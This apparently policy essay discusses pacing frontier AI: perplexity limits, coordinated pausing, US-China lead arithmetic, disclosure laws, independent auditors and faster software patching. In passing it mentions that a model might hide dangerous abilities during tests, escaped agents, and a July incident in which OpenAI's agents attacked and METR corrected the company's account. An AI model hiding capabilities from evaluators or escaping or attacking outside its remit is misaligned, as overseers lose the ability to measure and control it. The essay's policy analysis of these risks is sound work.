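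OpenAI wants to measure progress with perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text:

*perplexity = e^(average of −log p)*

Here p is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. If the model gave every correct token a probability of one in eight, its perplexity would be 8. Lower perplexity means better predictions. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) calls perplexity a good candidate for such a measure. He quotes a METR employee who prefers it to counting computing power alone, because more efficient methods can improve a model without extra chips.

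Anthropic replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), publishing its own figures and offering to collaborate on shared measures. But Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Developers calculate it before reinforcement learning, so a limit on perplexity would encourage them to put more effort into that stage.

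Some evidence supports Kaplan's objection. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, found that open-weight models at a fixed perplexity still improved about half as fast as the best open-weight models overall (95% interval 35 to 75%). If closed models behave the same way, a strict limit on perplexity would at most halve the pace of progress. Developers might also get better at working around the limit.

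Limits could instead depend on a model's dangerous abilities. *Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett) proposes that when tests find such abilities in a model, its developer pauses some of its work and other developers pause related work. This targets the danger more directly, but a model might hide its abilities during a test. Competition law may also prevent rivals from agreeing to pause, and Amodei says some kinds of coordination would need government support.

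The main objection to slowing down is that an autocracy could take the lead. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, makes this charge against Amodei's plan. Anthropic itself argues that democracies must lead so that they can shape the rules for AI. A simple formula shows how long a lead might last:

*months until the lead is gone = lead in months ÷ (rival's speed − leader's speed)*

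If American developers have a seven-month lead and slow to half speed while Chinese developers continue at full speed, the lead disappears in 14 months. If the Chinese developers slow to three-quarters speed because they depend partly on distilling American models, the lead lasts 28 months. A short slowdown is therefore less harmful than critics suggest, but an American slowdown lasting years would probably give up the lead.

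In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still rejects a complete pause, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first. He would combine slower development with export controls and talks with China. The White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but says Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. Bauschard asks how a small advantage in models would become military domination when factories, energy and alliances also matter. This is a strong objection to treating every month of lead as decisive, but it is weaker for hacking, where a better model could be useful immediately.

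In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that competition is dangerous but objects to the industry regulating itself. He points out that Anthropic was leading the race when Amodei proposed slowing it. Limits could protect the leaders from smaller rivals.

The White House accord that six companies signed in September doesn't solve this problem. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up part of the accord's message as "police yourselves". Amodei's November proposal for a law that includes speed limits is better, as long as public officials set the limits and someone independent checks them.

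### Measures that reduce several risks

**Disclosure rules** can reveal escaped agents, stolen weights and dangerous internal models before they cause greater harm. In June 2026, OpenAI proposed turning state AI laws, including California's SB 53, into federal law, according to the Institute for Security and Technology. There is little evidence yet on what these laws achieve, and SB 53 didn't require OpenAI to report the July break-in.

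American laws requiring companies to disclose data breaches are roughly comparable to AI incident reporting rules. Sasha Romanosky and colleagues estimated in 2011 that these laws reduced identity theft from breaches by about 6%, a modest benefit. AI incident rules might do more if regulators could act on the reports, but companies should be able to report unrepaired flaws confidentially so that attackers don't learn about them.

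**Outside auditors** can check security, misuse safeguards and hidden loyalties at the same time. METR investigated the July attack and corrected OpenAI's first account of why its agents had attacked, although OpenAI hadn't allowed METR to examine its safeguards.

How auditors get paid may matter as much as what they can see. Esther Duflo and colleagues ran an experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, where companies normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. The researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their work. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less. Pollution is easier to measure than a model's loyalties, but AI companies that chose their own auditors would have the same reason to pick lenient ones.

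**Faster software repair** protects hospitals from criminals, model weights from thieves and citizens from foreign spies. In May 2017, the WannaCry attack spread through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had fixed 59 days earlier. It disrupted at least 80 of the 236 National Health Service trusts in England. Britain's National Audit Office found that the infected organisations could have protected themselves with fairly simple steps, such as installing the fix. Paying software maintainers and helping hospitals install updates would be useful even if AI progress stopped.

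When a software flaw is repaired, intelligence agencies can lose a way to spy on other countries. The NSA had discovered the flaw behind WannaCry and reportedly used it for more than five years. It warned Microsoft only after learning that someone had probably stolen its attack code. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the code a month after Microsoft released the fix. As models make it easier for several countries to find the same flaw, keeping a flaw secret will give an agency a shorter advantage while leaving its own country's hospitals exposed.
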